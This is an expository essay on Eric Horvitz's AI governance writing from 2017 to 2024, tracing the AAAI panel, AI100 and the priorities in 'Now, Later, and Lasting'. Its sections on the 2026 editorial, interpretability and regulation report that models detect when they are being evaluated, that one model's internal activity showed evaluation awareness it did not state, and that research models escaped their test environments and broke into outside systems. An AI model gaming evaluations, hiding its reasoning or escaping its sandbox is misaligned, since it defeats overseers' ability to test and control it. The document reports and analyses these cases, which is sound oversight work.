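# Eric Horvitz's essays on AI governance priorities, from "AI, people, and society" (2017) to "Now, Later, and Lasting" (2024)

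## The 2017 editorial and the origins of the 2024 paper

Eric Horvitz, the Chief Scientific Officer of Microsoft, has twice published a short statement of what society should do about artificial intelligence (AI). The first, "AI, people, and society", was a one-page editorial in the journal *Science* of 7 July 2017. The second, *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), set out ten priorities for research, policy and practice. Both concern AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, company practices and research programmes people use to try to steer the technology. Neither contains new data or a long argument, so they are mostly of interest for which concerns Horvitz included, what he wanted done about them, and how his answers changed.

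When he wrote the editorial, Horvitz was a technical fellow at Microsoft and directed its research labs. He holds a medical degree and a doctorate, and he studies how machines can make decisions under uncertainty and work with people. According to Microsoft, he has also chaired Aether, its internal committee on AI and ethics, and served on the council that advises the US president on science and technology.

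### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The essays trace back to a panel that Horvitz commissioned in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel's brief was to consider the long-term effects of AI on society, including the prospect of machines that match or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to fears that people might lose control of them. Two of the 25 members whom AAAI lists, Sheila McIlraith and Peter Stone, later co-wrote the 2024 paper with Horvitz.

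After months of discussion by email and phone, members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. The chairs liked the symbolism but did not emphasize the parallel. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own research, with urgent decisions to make, whereas AI researchers in 2009 openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

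In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised the work of three subgroups. The subgroup on pace and control doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. It suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention to shorter-term problems that researchers could act on. Even so, panelists saw value in research on verifying the range of behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that its likelihood could become a technical question.

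The other two subgroups studied nearer-term issues. One examined privacy, the handover of control between people and machines, and the possibility that criminals or hostile governments would build malware able to learn about its victims. The panel knew of no such malware at the time. The other subgroup considered the legal and ethical questions of who is liable when an autonomous system causes unforeseen harm, and how people will respond to machines that appear to care about them but have no such feelings.

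In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from some years after the panel, Selman recalled that members had generally favoured careful study without urgent action and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. By his account, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently five years later, mainly because machine perception had begun to work.

### AI100, the AI Index and the Partnership on AI

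Horvitz concluded that a single panel could not settle questions of this size. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes the programme he proposed to Stanford early that year, which would return to the same questions for a century. Stanford accepted, and the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) began in December 2014. A standing committee with rotating membership runs it. Every five years the committee recruits a separate study panel, which spends about a year assessing how AI has advanced and how it is affecting people, and publishes a report with recommendations. The committee can also call for special studies in between.

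The founding memo lists eighteen topics, which include most of what Horvitz put into the two essays: privacy, persuasion and democracy, liability, jobs, weapons, criminal AI, safety, and people's psychological dependence on intelligent software. Loss of control has a separate heading. Horvitz treated it cautiously, suggesting that research might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible or how to make them less likely. He thought anxieties should be addressed "even if they are unwarranted", and he also worried that they could slow or shut down useful research. He wrote that delays in using AI in fields such as healthcare were already causing deaths, and he expected this harm to continue to outweigh the concerns that some people had voiced.

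The committee had planned to take several years over the first study. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, explain that AI was entering daily life too quickly for that, so Stone and a panel of 17 worked faster and published in September 2016. They covered eight areas of life in North American cities, from transport to entertainment, and left military uses for a later panel. A second report followed in 2021. The third, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out in November 2026. Michael Wooldridge chaired its study panel, according to a seminar announcement of the same title from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026).

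The tone changed considerably over that decade. Looking back on the first report in 2018, Grosz and Stone still classed general-purpose AI as science fiction. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the 2026 report's twelve main findings, one of which is that risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging. Horvitz's two essays appeared between the first and third reports.

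Five years is a long time in AI, and AI100 soon added an annual publication, the AI Index, which tracks the volume of AI activity, technical progress and effects on society. Its first report appeared in December 2017. The Index has since become an independent initiative at Stanford HAI, which published the ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026).

Horvitz also co-founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit in which companies, academics and civil society groups draw up best practices for developing and using AI, and he later chaired its board. AI100, by contrast, studies AI and reports its findings. Horvitz presents both as good news in 2017, though neither can compel anyone to do anything.

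### The editorial in *Science*

Horvitz opens the editorial with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who complained that stories commonly portrayed robots as devices that always destroy their creators. Asimov responded with his "laws of robotics", rules meant to keep robots safe and benevolent. Horvitz then summarises the field's history: the 1955 proposal in which the phrase "artificial intelligence" first appeared, the slow growth of methods for perception, learning and reasoning, and the recent jump in accuracy from "deep learning", a technique for recognising patterns with layered neural networks. He notes that consumers already had speech translation and partly self-driving cars, but that many hard problems remained and much of human intellect still mystified AI scientists.

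The concerns come next, and Horvitz sorts them by distance. Some people, he writes, fear superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and the loss of control over it. Others have concentrated on nearer-term problems, and his example is bias. Hospitals and courts use classifiers, programs that learn from past records to sort new cases, and if the records carry a hidden bias, the program's conclusions will be unfair or wrong. He then runs through the rest in one sentence:

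- the law and ethics of decisions that machines make on their own
- the difficulty of explaining how a system reached its conclusion
- surveillance that threatens civil liberties
- manipulation aimed precisely at persuading individuals
- criminal uses
- destabilising effects in military applications
- the loss of jobs and wider inequality of wealth.

Horvitz's wording favors the concerns on this list over the fear of superintelligence. He calls the listed concerns "imminent" and states them in his own voice. He attributes the fear of superintelligence to other people and says it echoes "age-old stories", which groups it with the tales that Asimov had rejected a few paragraphs earlier. A reader in 2017 could reasonably have thought he was politely setting the subject aside.

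His proposals partly point the other way. On longer-term issues, he asks for conversations to bridge "differences of opinion" about superintelligence and malevolent AI. To make those conversations more productive, he suggests spelling out the steps by which AI could reach a dangerous state and what that state would be. He also suggests bringing in engineers who know software verification (proving that a program stays within set limits), security, and failsafe design (building systems that cause no harm when they break down). The 2009 panel had wanted to reassure the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. By 2017, Horvitz was treating the matter as an open disagreement among informed people, on which technical work might make progress.

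He recommends focused studies, monitoring and analysis of AI's general influence, in both the short and long term, by groups that include social scientists, psychologists, economists and lawyers as well as computer scientists. He reports that much of this work has begun, citing the AAAI panel, AI100, workshops and studies at the US National Academies, a two-year study of automation and the American workforce, and the Partnership on AI. He closes by returning to Asimov, who argued that if knowledge is dangerous, the answer is wisdom, not ignorance, and that people should learn to handle the danger safely. Horvitz agrees and asks for "intellectual curiosity, care, and collaboration".

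Horvitz does not propose a law, a regulator or a limit on what anyone may build in the editorial. He includes lawyers as participants in the studies, and the Partnership's best practices are the closest he comes to a rule. He also does not say what a study would have to find before a government or a company should act on it. That is a gap in the argument from Asimov, since learning to handle a danger safely may sometimes mean forbidding things.

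### Was the missing law only a matter of space?

The editorial is only one page long, so its lack of legislative proposals might not be significant. Horvitz had more room seven months earlier, when he submitted a fifteen-page written statement to a US Senate subcommittee for a hearing on 30 November 2016, at which he also testified. In *AI, Responsibility, and Society*, a reading list on his website, he calls it the first Congressional hearing on AI.

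In *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) covers nearly the same challenges as the editorial, but in more detail. He discusses jobs, safety, the ethics of autonomous decisions, bias, manipulation, privacy and cybersecurity. On bias, for instance, he considers models that help judges decide on bail, and explains that these can go wrong because of how officials collected the data, because the data are old, or because the people being assessed differ from those in the records. On safety, he describes how engineers can check a system's behaviour in advance or monitor it as it runs, and how methods from control theory can keep the chance of failure below a chosen level if their assumptions hold. He comes closest to discussing loss of control in a sentence about fears that smart systems might alter their own machinery, which he treats as one more direction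 for research.

The statement strikes a different balance, with much of it about benefits. Horvitz told the senators that, by recent estimates, preventable hospital errors were killing nearly a thousand Americans a day, and that AI able to catch such errors could save tens of thousands of patients a year. These figures support the argument he made in his 2014 memo that delay would do harm.

He recommended public funding for AI research and for the study of its social effects, easier access to government data, training for workers, and cooperation on ethical guidelines. He said more formal industry standards might make sense later if they did not impede innovation. He also wanted policy frameworks to protect privacy, again "without limiting innovation". The editorial does not propose a law specific to AI. Its fifteen pages had room for such a proposal, so the omission seems deliberate.

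It is harder to say whether this position was Horvitz's own or Microsoft's. He told the subcommittee that he was speaking in his role at Microsoft, which had an interest in light regulation. But the view was common among AI researchers at the time. The first AI100 panel, most of whose members did not work for Microsoft, had warned three months earlier that "poorly informed regulation that stifles innovation would be a tragic mistake". Horvitz also did not oppose legal rules in principle. In the 2014 memo, he had asked whether liability rules needed revision and whether some "lightweight" regulation could protect people from unwanted inferences about them.

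Horvitz (2017) made the same case within Microsoft in *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences*, a blog post from the month of the editorial, where he again asked computer scientists to work with psychologists, lawyers and economists to track the effects of AI. He also described the new Aether panel, which had members from every division of the company and was set up to advise senior management on best practices and anticipate abuses of AI.

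### The 2024 paper

Horvitz wrote the 2024 paper with three other computer scientists: Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, who was also executive director of Sony AI America. Stone was the past chair of AI100's standing committee, Conitzer was the current chair, and McIlraith was the chair-elect. AI100 now lists McIlraith as chair. The four wrote as "a founder and leaders" of the project, ten years after its launch.

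They posted the text on arXiv, a public server for research papers, in April 2024. *Now, Later, and Lasting* appeared in the June issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, under the label "Opinion". The two versions differ only in small changes of phrasing. The piece is about two pages long, with a short introduction, ten numbered paragraphs and a short conclusion. The priorities, in order, are scientific foundations; safety, reliability and equity; regulation; disinformation; resources; vibrancy of academy; jobs and economy; diplomacy; deep currents (the slow psychological and cultural effects of AI); and catastrophic outcomes.

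Horvitz and colleagues say that the coming decades may be a turning point comparable to the industrial revolution, and that their recommendations together address both short-term and long-term effects. They rightly concede that the list is "high-level and broad" and does not deal with every complexity, and say they meant it to start discussion, not to supply definitive answers. No priority comes with a budget, a deadline or a named body to carry it out, so whether anyone has followed the advice will often be a matter of judgment.

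The reference list is also thin, with six entries. Five are to AI100, its founding memo, its reports or the AI Index, and the sixth is to a 1950 paper by Alan Turing. None provides outside evidence for a particular recommendation, and the 2017 editorial is not among them. The paper is better understood as a product of AI100 than as a sequel to the editorial, although Horvitz contributed to both and they overlap heavily.

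Most of the concerns of 2017 return in the 2024 paper. The most striking omission is military use, which Horvitz had raised in 2014 and again in 2017. Two years after the 2024 paper, the third AI100 panel included military AI among its main findings, as a force already at work in active conflicts. The 2024 paper also no longer treats surveillance as a separate subject. Some concerns that first appear in the essays in 2024 were raised earlier elsewhere. Dependence on AI companions, for example, follows from the 2009 panel's discussion of machines with simulated feelings and from the 2014 memo. The call for laws that would keep some powerful systems off the market has no precedent in Horvitz's earlier texts and is the clearest break with the approach of 2016 and 2017.

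| Subject | 2017 editorial | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and unfair decisions | Yes | Priority 2 |
| Explaining a system's conclusions | Yes | Priority 1, within a wider call to understand AI |
| Law and ethics of autonomous decisions | Yes | Only through general oversight, priority 3 |
| Surveillance | Yes | No; civil liberties and human rights appear in priorities 4 and 8 |
| Manipulation | Yes | Priority 4 |
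| Criminal use | Yes | Priorities 4 and 10, as malicious use |
| Military use | Yes | No |
| Jobs and inequality | Yes | Priority 7 |
| Loss of human control | Yes, as a difference of opinion | Priority 10, as a risk to investigate and prevent |
| University access to data and computing power | No | Priority 5 |
| Brain drain from universities to industry | No | Priority 6 |
| International diplomacy | No | Priority 8 |
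| Dependence on AI companions | No | Priority 9 |
| AI-designed pathogens | No | Priority 10 |
| Legal bars to deployment | No | Priority 10 |

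## Priorities on understanding AI, universities, work and psychological effects

Horvitz and colleagues do not say who should carry out their priorities. Priorities 1, 5, 6, 7 and 9 mostly call for research, resources and measurement, so they are presumably aimed at the governments, companies, universities and foundations that fund such work.

### Priority 1: Scientific Foundations

Under priority 1, Horvitz and colleagues ask for heavy investment in research on what AI systems can and cannot do. They want researchers to find the principles behind the systems' behaviour, correct deficiencies, make it possible for people to guide and oversee the systems, and work on alternatives to current techniques. They give special weight to sudden advances, such as emergent phenomena, which are unpredicted abilities that appear as developers make a neural model larger. Such abilities make oversight harder,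 because tests on a small model may not reveal what a larger one can do.

Priority 2 is the most similar to priority 1. It also concerns research funding, but for making models safer, fairer, more accurate and more reliable. Engineers can do much of that by testing models and patching the failures they find. Priority 1 is to learn why models behave as they do, which would help people anticipate failures that nobody has tested for.

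In his June essay *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) explains why this matters so much to him. He began his career helping to build AI on probability theory and utility theory, the mathematics of uncertain belief and of choice. A medical program of this kind contains explicit probabilities for each disease given the symptoms, and explicit values for the possible results of treatment. For each action, it multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds these products to get the expected utility. It then recommends the action with the highest expected utility. A doctor who doubts the advice can trace it to a particular number and dispute that number.

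Horvitz writes that much of the detailed operation of generative models "remains a mystery", and that researchers now study them by experiment, similar to the way neuroscientists study nervous systems. He wants a theory that connects what researchers observe in neural networks with the well-understood principles of inference and action. He hopes to see such connections within a decade, by about 2034, which is the closest he comes to a timetable for priority 1.

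### The 2026 editorial with Robert West

In June 2026, Horvitz and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss technical university EPFL, published another editorial in *Science*, "A narrowing window to understand AI". According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they argue that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of how it works, and attribute this to three trends.

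Using AI to design and refine other AI can improve performance with each round while leaving engineers with less insight into how the improvement came about. Horvitz and West call this "operational opacity." They suggest that systems that contribute to their own development should produce explanations and supporting information for people to examine.

As AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, exchange more messages across larger networks, their messages could drift away from human language and patterns of reasoning. The agents would still coordinate successfully, but an outside observer could no longer follow how they reached a decision. Horvitz and West call this "interactional opacity". They want researchers to study these networks closely and to encourage forms of communication that people can read.

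The remaining trend is toward agents that stay active for long periods and become part of someone's daily life. Through repeated contact, such an agent can build a detailed model of a person's preferences, motives and what Horvitz and West call "latent drivers", including fear and the need to belong. Meanwhile, people understand these systems less and less. This imbalance matters for persuasion as well as for science, because whoever controls the agent could use what it has inferred about the user.

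TechRadar also reports a concern that models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated and could then give the answers evaluators expect. Horvitz and West therefore want tests that resemble real use, in addition to the standard benchmarks. They also worry that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". Research alone cannot fix that, because even good explanations would not help if people did not want them.

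Horvitz's view of what people need to understand about AI has widened. In the 2017 editorial he was concerned with explaining how a system reached a conclusion. In 2024 he and his co-authors wanted to understand the principles behind whole models. By 2026 the focus was on the process that produces the models and the networks in which they operate. But his standard of success has become more modest. Horvitz and West do not expect anyone to understand every parameter (the adjustable numbers inside a model, of which there can be as many as a trillion), and they think partial understanding is useful if it exposes risks early enough for people to act.

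### What laboratories can see inside their models

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from the activity inside it, have moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that the team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. A complete account has proven difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move a year earlier, giving up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of practical problems on which it could measure progress, as Lewis Smith reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

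Tools that give a partial explanation of a model have done better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presented a way to translate a model's internal state into ordinary sentences. At each step, a language model represents information as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The method uses two copies of the model. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the original numbers from that description alone. The researchers train the pair together to make the rebuilt list as close as possible to the original. This training favours informative descriptions, because leaving out important information makes the reconstruction worse.

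The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the team checked its findings by other methods. When the team used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its public release, it found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was under evaluation, though its written output did not mention this. These cases strongly support Horvitz and West's concern about testing.

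It also exposes a weakness in one of their remedies, because a model that can register something important without writing it down may leave out what people most need to know when it explains its own development. Lindsey reports that the problem is growing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Developers would have to compare a system's explanations with its internal activity. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

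So the record on priority 1 is mixed. Two of the leading laboratories have invested in understanding their models, and the work now helps people oversee them. But the same teams have lowered their ambitions for understanding the principles behind the models' behaviour, which the paper mentions first. Their reasons are sensible, since models are already misbehaving and someone has to investigate, but this shift leaves more of the slow theoretical work to universities, which often lack access to the models.

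### Priority 5: Resources

Horvitz and colleagues want scholars and students to "participate fully in frontier research" and to take up problems when they first arise. To make this possible, they propose reducing the differences between universities and companies in access to data, computing power, analytical tools and models. They do not specify whether companies should share what they have or governments should pay for public equivalents. Priority 6 deals with people leaving universities for industry. A lack of computing power gives researchers a reason to leave, but a university could keep all its professors and still be unable to train a large model.

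Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index gives a rough measure of the gap between companies and universities. Of 102 notable AI models released in 2025, companies produced 93 (91.2%) and universities produced two. Five came from collaborations between companies and universities, and two from other organisations. The list is incomplete because the research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand, using criteria such as technical advances, historical significance or frequent citation, but a few different choices would not change the margin much.

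A university can also learn a great deal from someone else's model if it has enough access, but access is often limited. Developers released 81 of the 102 models without their training code, and made that code open source for only four. The most common form of release, used for 47 models, was an interface that lets outsiders send requests and receive answers. Scholars can test a model's behaviour that way, but they cannot inspect its activations or repeat its training. The second most common form gives them more to work with, because anyone may download, use and modify the model's weights (its learned parameters). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their translation tool for several popular open models, so academics can try the method on those, though not on Claude.

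Money also matters less in some areas. Stanford HAI notes that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit institute Ai2, matched the company xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its training data was carefully selected and cleaned. Most large AI models built for science come from collaborations between sectors. One of them, the genomics model GPN-Star, beat a model nearly 200 times its size. Specialist knowledge and good data seem to make up for some of the shortage of computing power, at least on narrower problems.

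They do not help outsiders check what companies report about their own most advanced systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz cites disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting this, but observes that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it. Priority 5 is meant to prevent this situation, in which scholars learn of a problem when a company chooses to tell them.

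Horvitz recalls in his June 2024 essay that he studied an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in August 2022, months before its release, and felt that experts in other fields should see it too. He obtained permission to share the confidential model with some of them, which led to the AI Anthology, a collection of their views. These experts got early access because a senior person at Microsoft asked for it. Priority 5 would be most useful if it replaced such favours with a regular right of access, but "Now, Later, and Lasting" does not propose one.

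### Priority 6: Vibrancy of Academy

Priority 6 has the clearest audience of the five, since universities and their funders are the ones who can provide the "incentives and support structures" it calls for. Horvitz and colleagues want to slow the loss of faculty and the most promising students to industry. They are concerned about teaching as well as research, because if the best computer scientists leave, fewer remain to train their successors.

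Recent figures on new graduates are better than the phrase "brain drain" suggests. Stanford HAI reports that the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and that the additional graduates took jobs in academia, not industry. "Now, Later, and Lasting" is unlikely to have caused the increase, because it came out only in 2024. The paper's concern also extends to professors who resign and gifted students who join a company without starting a doctorate, but the figures leave them out. They also don't show whether the most able graduates are the ones leaving.

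Universities may face a separate shortage that the paper does not mention. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. American computer science departments recruit heavily from abroad, so better terms for existing staff would address only part of their problem.

A move towards industry may not always be a loss. Peter Stone, for instance, combined his professorship with his post at Sony. Joint posts may keep people teaching who would otherwise have left, and can give students access to well-equipped laboratories, but they may also steer academic research towards an employer's interests. "Now, Later, and Lasting" does not discuss them, though they are among the few remedies already in wide use.

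### Priority 7: Jobs and Economy

Horvitz and colleagues call for rigorous monitoring of AI's effects on jobs and the economy, a task for economists and statistical agencies. They also want technologies and policies that spread prosperity and avoid widening inequality, which involves governments as well as companies. Finally, they want developers to prioritize systems in which people and AI work together, with human agency and contribution coming first.

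Horvitz gave an example of the last request in a talk at MIT in October 2025. According to The Tech's *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils*, he contrasted a tool that suggests changes to a person's own essay with one that writes the whole essay. He called the first empowering and the second disempowering, and argued that designers should build interfaces that favour the first. The choice is partly commercial, though, and many customers will pay for the finished essay.

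Software development is a good place to look for effects, because AI's measured productivity gains are clearest there. Stanford HAI reports that employment of US developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% from its 2024 level, while the number of older developers has continued to grow. This pattern is consistent with AI taking over the simpler tasks that companies used to give beginners, but it doesn't prove this, because employers who are nervous about the economy or who hired too many people earlier also tend to cut hiring first, which mainly hurts the young. A more convincing test would compare similar companies that adopted AI at different times, or young workers in occupations with more and less exposure to it.

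"Now, Later, and Lasting" treats collaboration between people and AI as a route to shared prosperity in priority 7, but a tool can make each worker more capable and still reduce the number of workers an employer needs. Studies cited by Stanford HAI put the productivity gains in customer support and software development at 14% to 26%. If the amount of work stayed fixed, gains of that size would let an employer do it with about 12% to 21% fewer people. Cheaper software may also increase demand, and then employment could hold up or grow. Well-designed tools alone will not determine how the gains are shared, and finding out which effect is larger requires evidence, which is a good reason for the monitoring the paper calls for.

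The paper makes no specific policy proposal for workers, such as a training scheme, tax or form of income support, though Horvitz had recommended training in his 2016 Senate statement. But in the June 2024 essay he rejects the idea that society must accept whatever results from a "laissez-fair" spread of the technology, a firmer position than his earlier insistence on not limiting innovation.

### Priority 9: Deep Currents

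Under priority 9, Horvitz and colleagues discuss slow effects that people may not notice or know how to measure, including changes in people's sense of identity and agency, excessive reliance on AI, and psychological dependence on AI companions, which people use for friendship or emotional support. They ask for deep investment in tracking these influences and for research across disciplines to anticipate them. Funders and social scientists are the natural audience, but companies would have to help too, since they hold the records of how people use their products.

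Priorities 7 and 9 overlap because both cover human agency, but priority 7 is about work and income, while priority 9 is about how people see themselves and relate to one another. In his June 2024 essay, Horvitz uses "deep currents" more broadly, to include education, the creative arts, scientific discovery, and jobs and the economy. The paper's narrower use is more helpful to researchers, who have to decide what to measure.

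AI companionship is the easiest of these currents to study. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on an online survey by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. It covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. About 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. In most countries, a medium rating was the most common.

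The survey is fairly reassuring about whether AI will replace human friends. Around 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and they generally considered those friendships their strongest. But young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, and those with friends they knew only online were more likely to turn to AI for company.

The link with loneliness has several possible explanations. Lonely people may seek out AI companions, time with a companion may crowd out human contact and make people lonelier, or something else may cause both. Gault quotes the researchers as saying that they cannot tell from their findings which of these is right. Family circumstances may be a common cause. The researchers found that young people with no trusted adult outside the family were more likely to have no friendships of any kind, even after accounting for country,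 age, gender and the quality of the relationship with parents. Someone in that position might well be both lonely and glad to have a chatbot that always answers.

If AI companions make people lonelier, there is a case for changing or restricting them, but if lonely people are simply looking for comfort, taking the companion away could leave them worse off. To tell the difference, researchers could follow the same people for several years and see whether loneliness or AI companionship comes first, or randomly ask some users to stop for a time and compare them with the rest. Horvitz and his co-authors named dependence as the effect, and a person can use an AI companion without depending on it. Researchers would therefore also need to measure dependence directly, for example by recording how users cope when a companion is unavailable.

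## Priorities on safety, regulation, disinformation, diplomacy and catastrophe

Governments have more to do under the other five priorities, which range from funding safety research to keeping some AI systems off the market. Priorities 2, 3 and 10 are easy to confuse because each partly concerns what to do when a powerful model may be unsafe. They differ mainly in how far they would constrain the company that built it.

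### An example: a model with an unforeseen ability

Suppose a company trains a model as a general office assistant, and its testers discover that it is also very good at breaking into computer networks. Nobody at the company intended or predicted this.

Under priority 2, funders would pay researchers to measure the ability and look for ways to contain it. The company would face friendly pressure to share what it had learned, but it could decline and release the model the same day.

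Under priority 3, auditors might examine the model, and the law would give the company reasons to report the ability and address it. A legislature could, for instance, fine companies that hide such discoveries and treat those that report them more leniently. The company might still be allowed to sell the model while it worked on a fix.

Under priority 10, the company would have to meet "standards of due diligence", meaning the care that a responsible developer should take, before it could release the model.

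### Priority 2: Safety, Reliability, Equity

Besides more research on safety and fairness, Horvitz and colleagues want the organisations building the largest models to share more about their "methods, practices, results, and experiences". Experiences would include failures and near misses, which other developers could learn from but a company has little reason to publish. The proposal is only to "encourage" this sharing, so companies could still share nothing.

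In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explains how encouragement can work in a competitive industry. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. But he does not think this is enough. He argues that one company's defection could put the public at risk even if most others operated safely, as reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

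The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, requires some openness from AI companies. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), companies that offer general-purpose models must document them and publish summaries of the content used in training. But under Article 55, regulators must keep confidential what companies tell them about the riskiest models, so this information does little to help developers learn from one another, which is part of Priority 2.

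The EU has delayed parts of the AI Act that bear on fairness. The Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, policing and the courts. Xinhua reports that some of these rules will now apply only from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2028. While they wait for these AI-specific rules, Europeans can still use ordinary discrimination law against biased software of the kind Horvitz described in 2017.

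### Priority 3: Regulation

Horvitz and colleagues want best practices, audits, laws and regulations that "incentivize" developers to report new capabilities and emergent phenomena, and to modify or otherwise address them. The focus on incentives makes sense because a developer is usually the first to know that its model can do something alarming, but reporting it may delay a launch or invite a lawsuit. Without a law, the developer often has more reason to say nothing.

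The AI Act is the best available test of this idea. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. Article 55 requires the companies behind these models to test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents.

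These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines, as Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model.

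The Act also rewards cooperation. Under Article 93, a company may offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. If the Commission fines a company, it must take such promises into account. This is close to what Horvitz and colleagues had in mind, except that the duty to report applies to serious incidents, and the company in the example has only discovered an ability. It would have to assess and reduce the risk, but if nobody had yet been harmed, it might not have an incident to report.

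Enforcement is a bigger worry. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. The Commission's new powers were not yet in force, so the episode does not show that they fail, but regulators, like scholars, depend on what others disclose. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may help. However, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began.

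#### Horvitz on the proposed US ban on state AI laws

In 2025, the Trump administration proposed a ten-year ban on US states regulating AI. At an AAAI meeting that June, Horvitz said that guidance, regulation and controls help the field advance, and that regulation "can speed us up done properly". The Guardian's *Regulation ‘done properly’ can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist* is the corrected version of a story that had him saying the ban would "hold us back". He had used those words to describe the argument against regulation, which he wanted scientists to answer.

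These remarks are not good evidence that Horvitz opposed the ban itself, though he did reject a common reason for it. His emphasis had certainly changed since his 2016 Senate statement.

The Guardian saw an apparent contradiction between Horvitz's remarks and reports that Microsoft was lobbying for the ban. Fred Humphries, a Microsoft vice-president, told the newspaper that the company wanted federal law to override state law on the safety and security of frontier models (the most advanced ones), while leaving the states room to act in their traditional areas. A person can consistently favour regulation and want it to be national, but the proposed ban would have stopped the states from regulating without putting federal rules in place.

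The ban failed in Congress. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, warned against overinterpreting the defeat. It attributed the defeat to how the ban's backers had drafted it to fit a special budget procedure, and noted that Senator Ted Cruz had promised to reintroduce it.

### Priority 4: Disinformation

Priority 4 deals with people who use AI to spread disinformation, manipulate others or impersonate them. Horvitz and colleagues mention three technical defences:

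- Content provenance is a record, attached to a file, of where the file came from and how people have changed it.
- Watermarking hides a signal in the content itself, which software can later detect.
- Fingerprinting turns a known file into a short signature, so that a platform can recognise copies of it.

Taking a screenshot can strip out a provenance record, heavy editing can damage a watermark, and fingerprinting only finds material that somebody has already identified.

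"Now, Later, and Lasting" also calls on governments to investigate new laws and enforcement, and the EU has already adopted rules. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, companies must mark the output of their generative systems so that software can detect it as artificial. The law firm Reed Smith, in *Always read the label*, notes that systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. That group includes nearly every service people use today, as Notebookcheck points out, so nobody can yet know how well the marks work. Some companies started early, including OpenAI, which uses both provenance records and watermarks.

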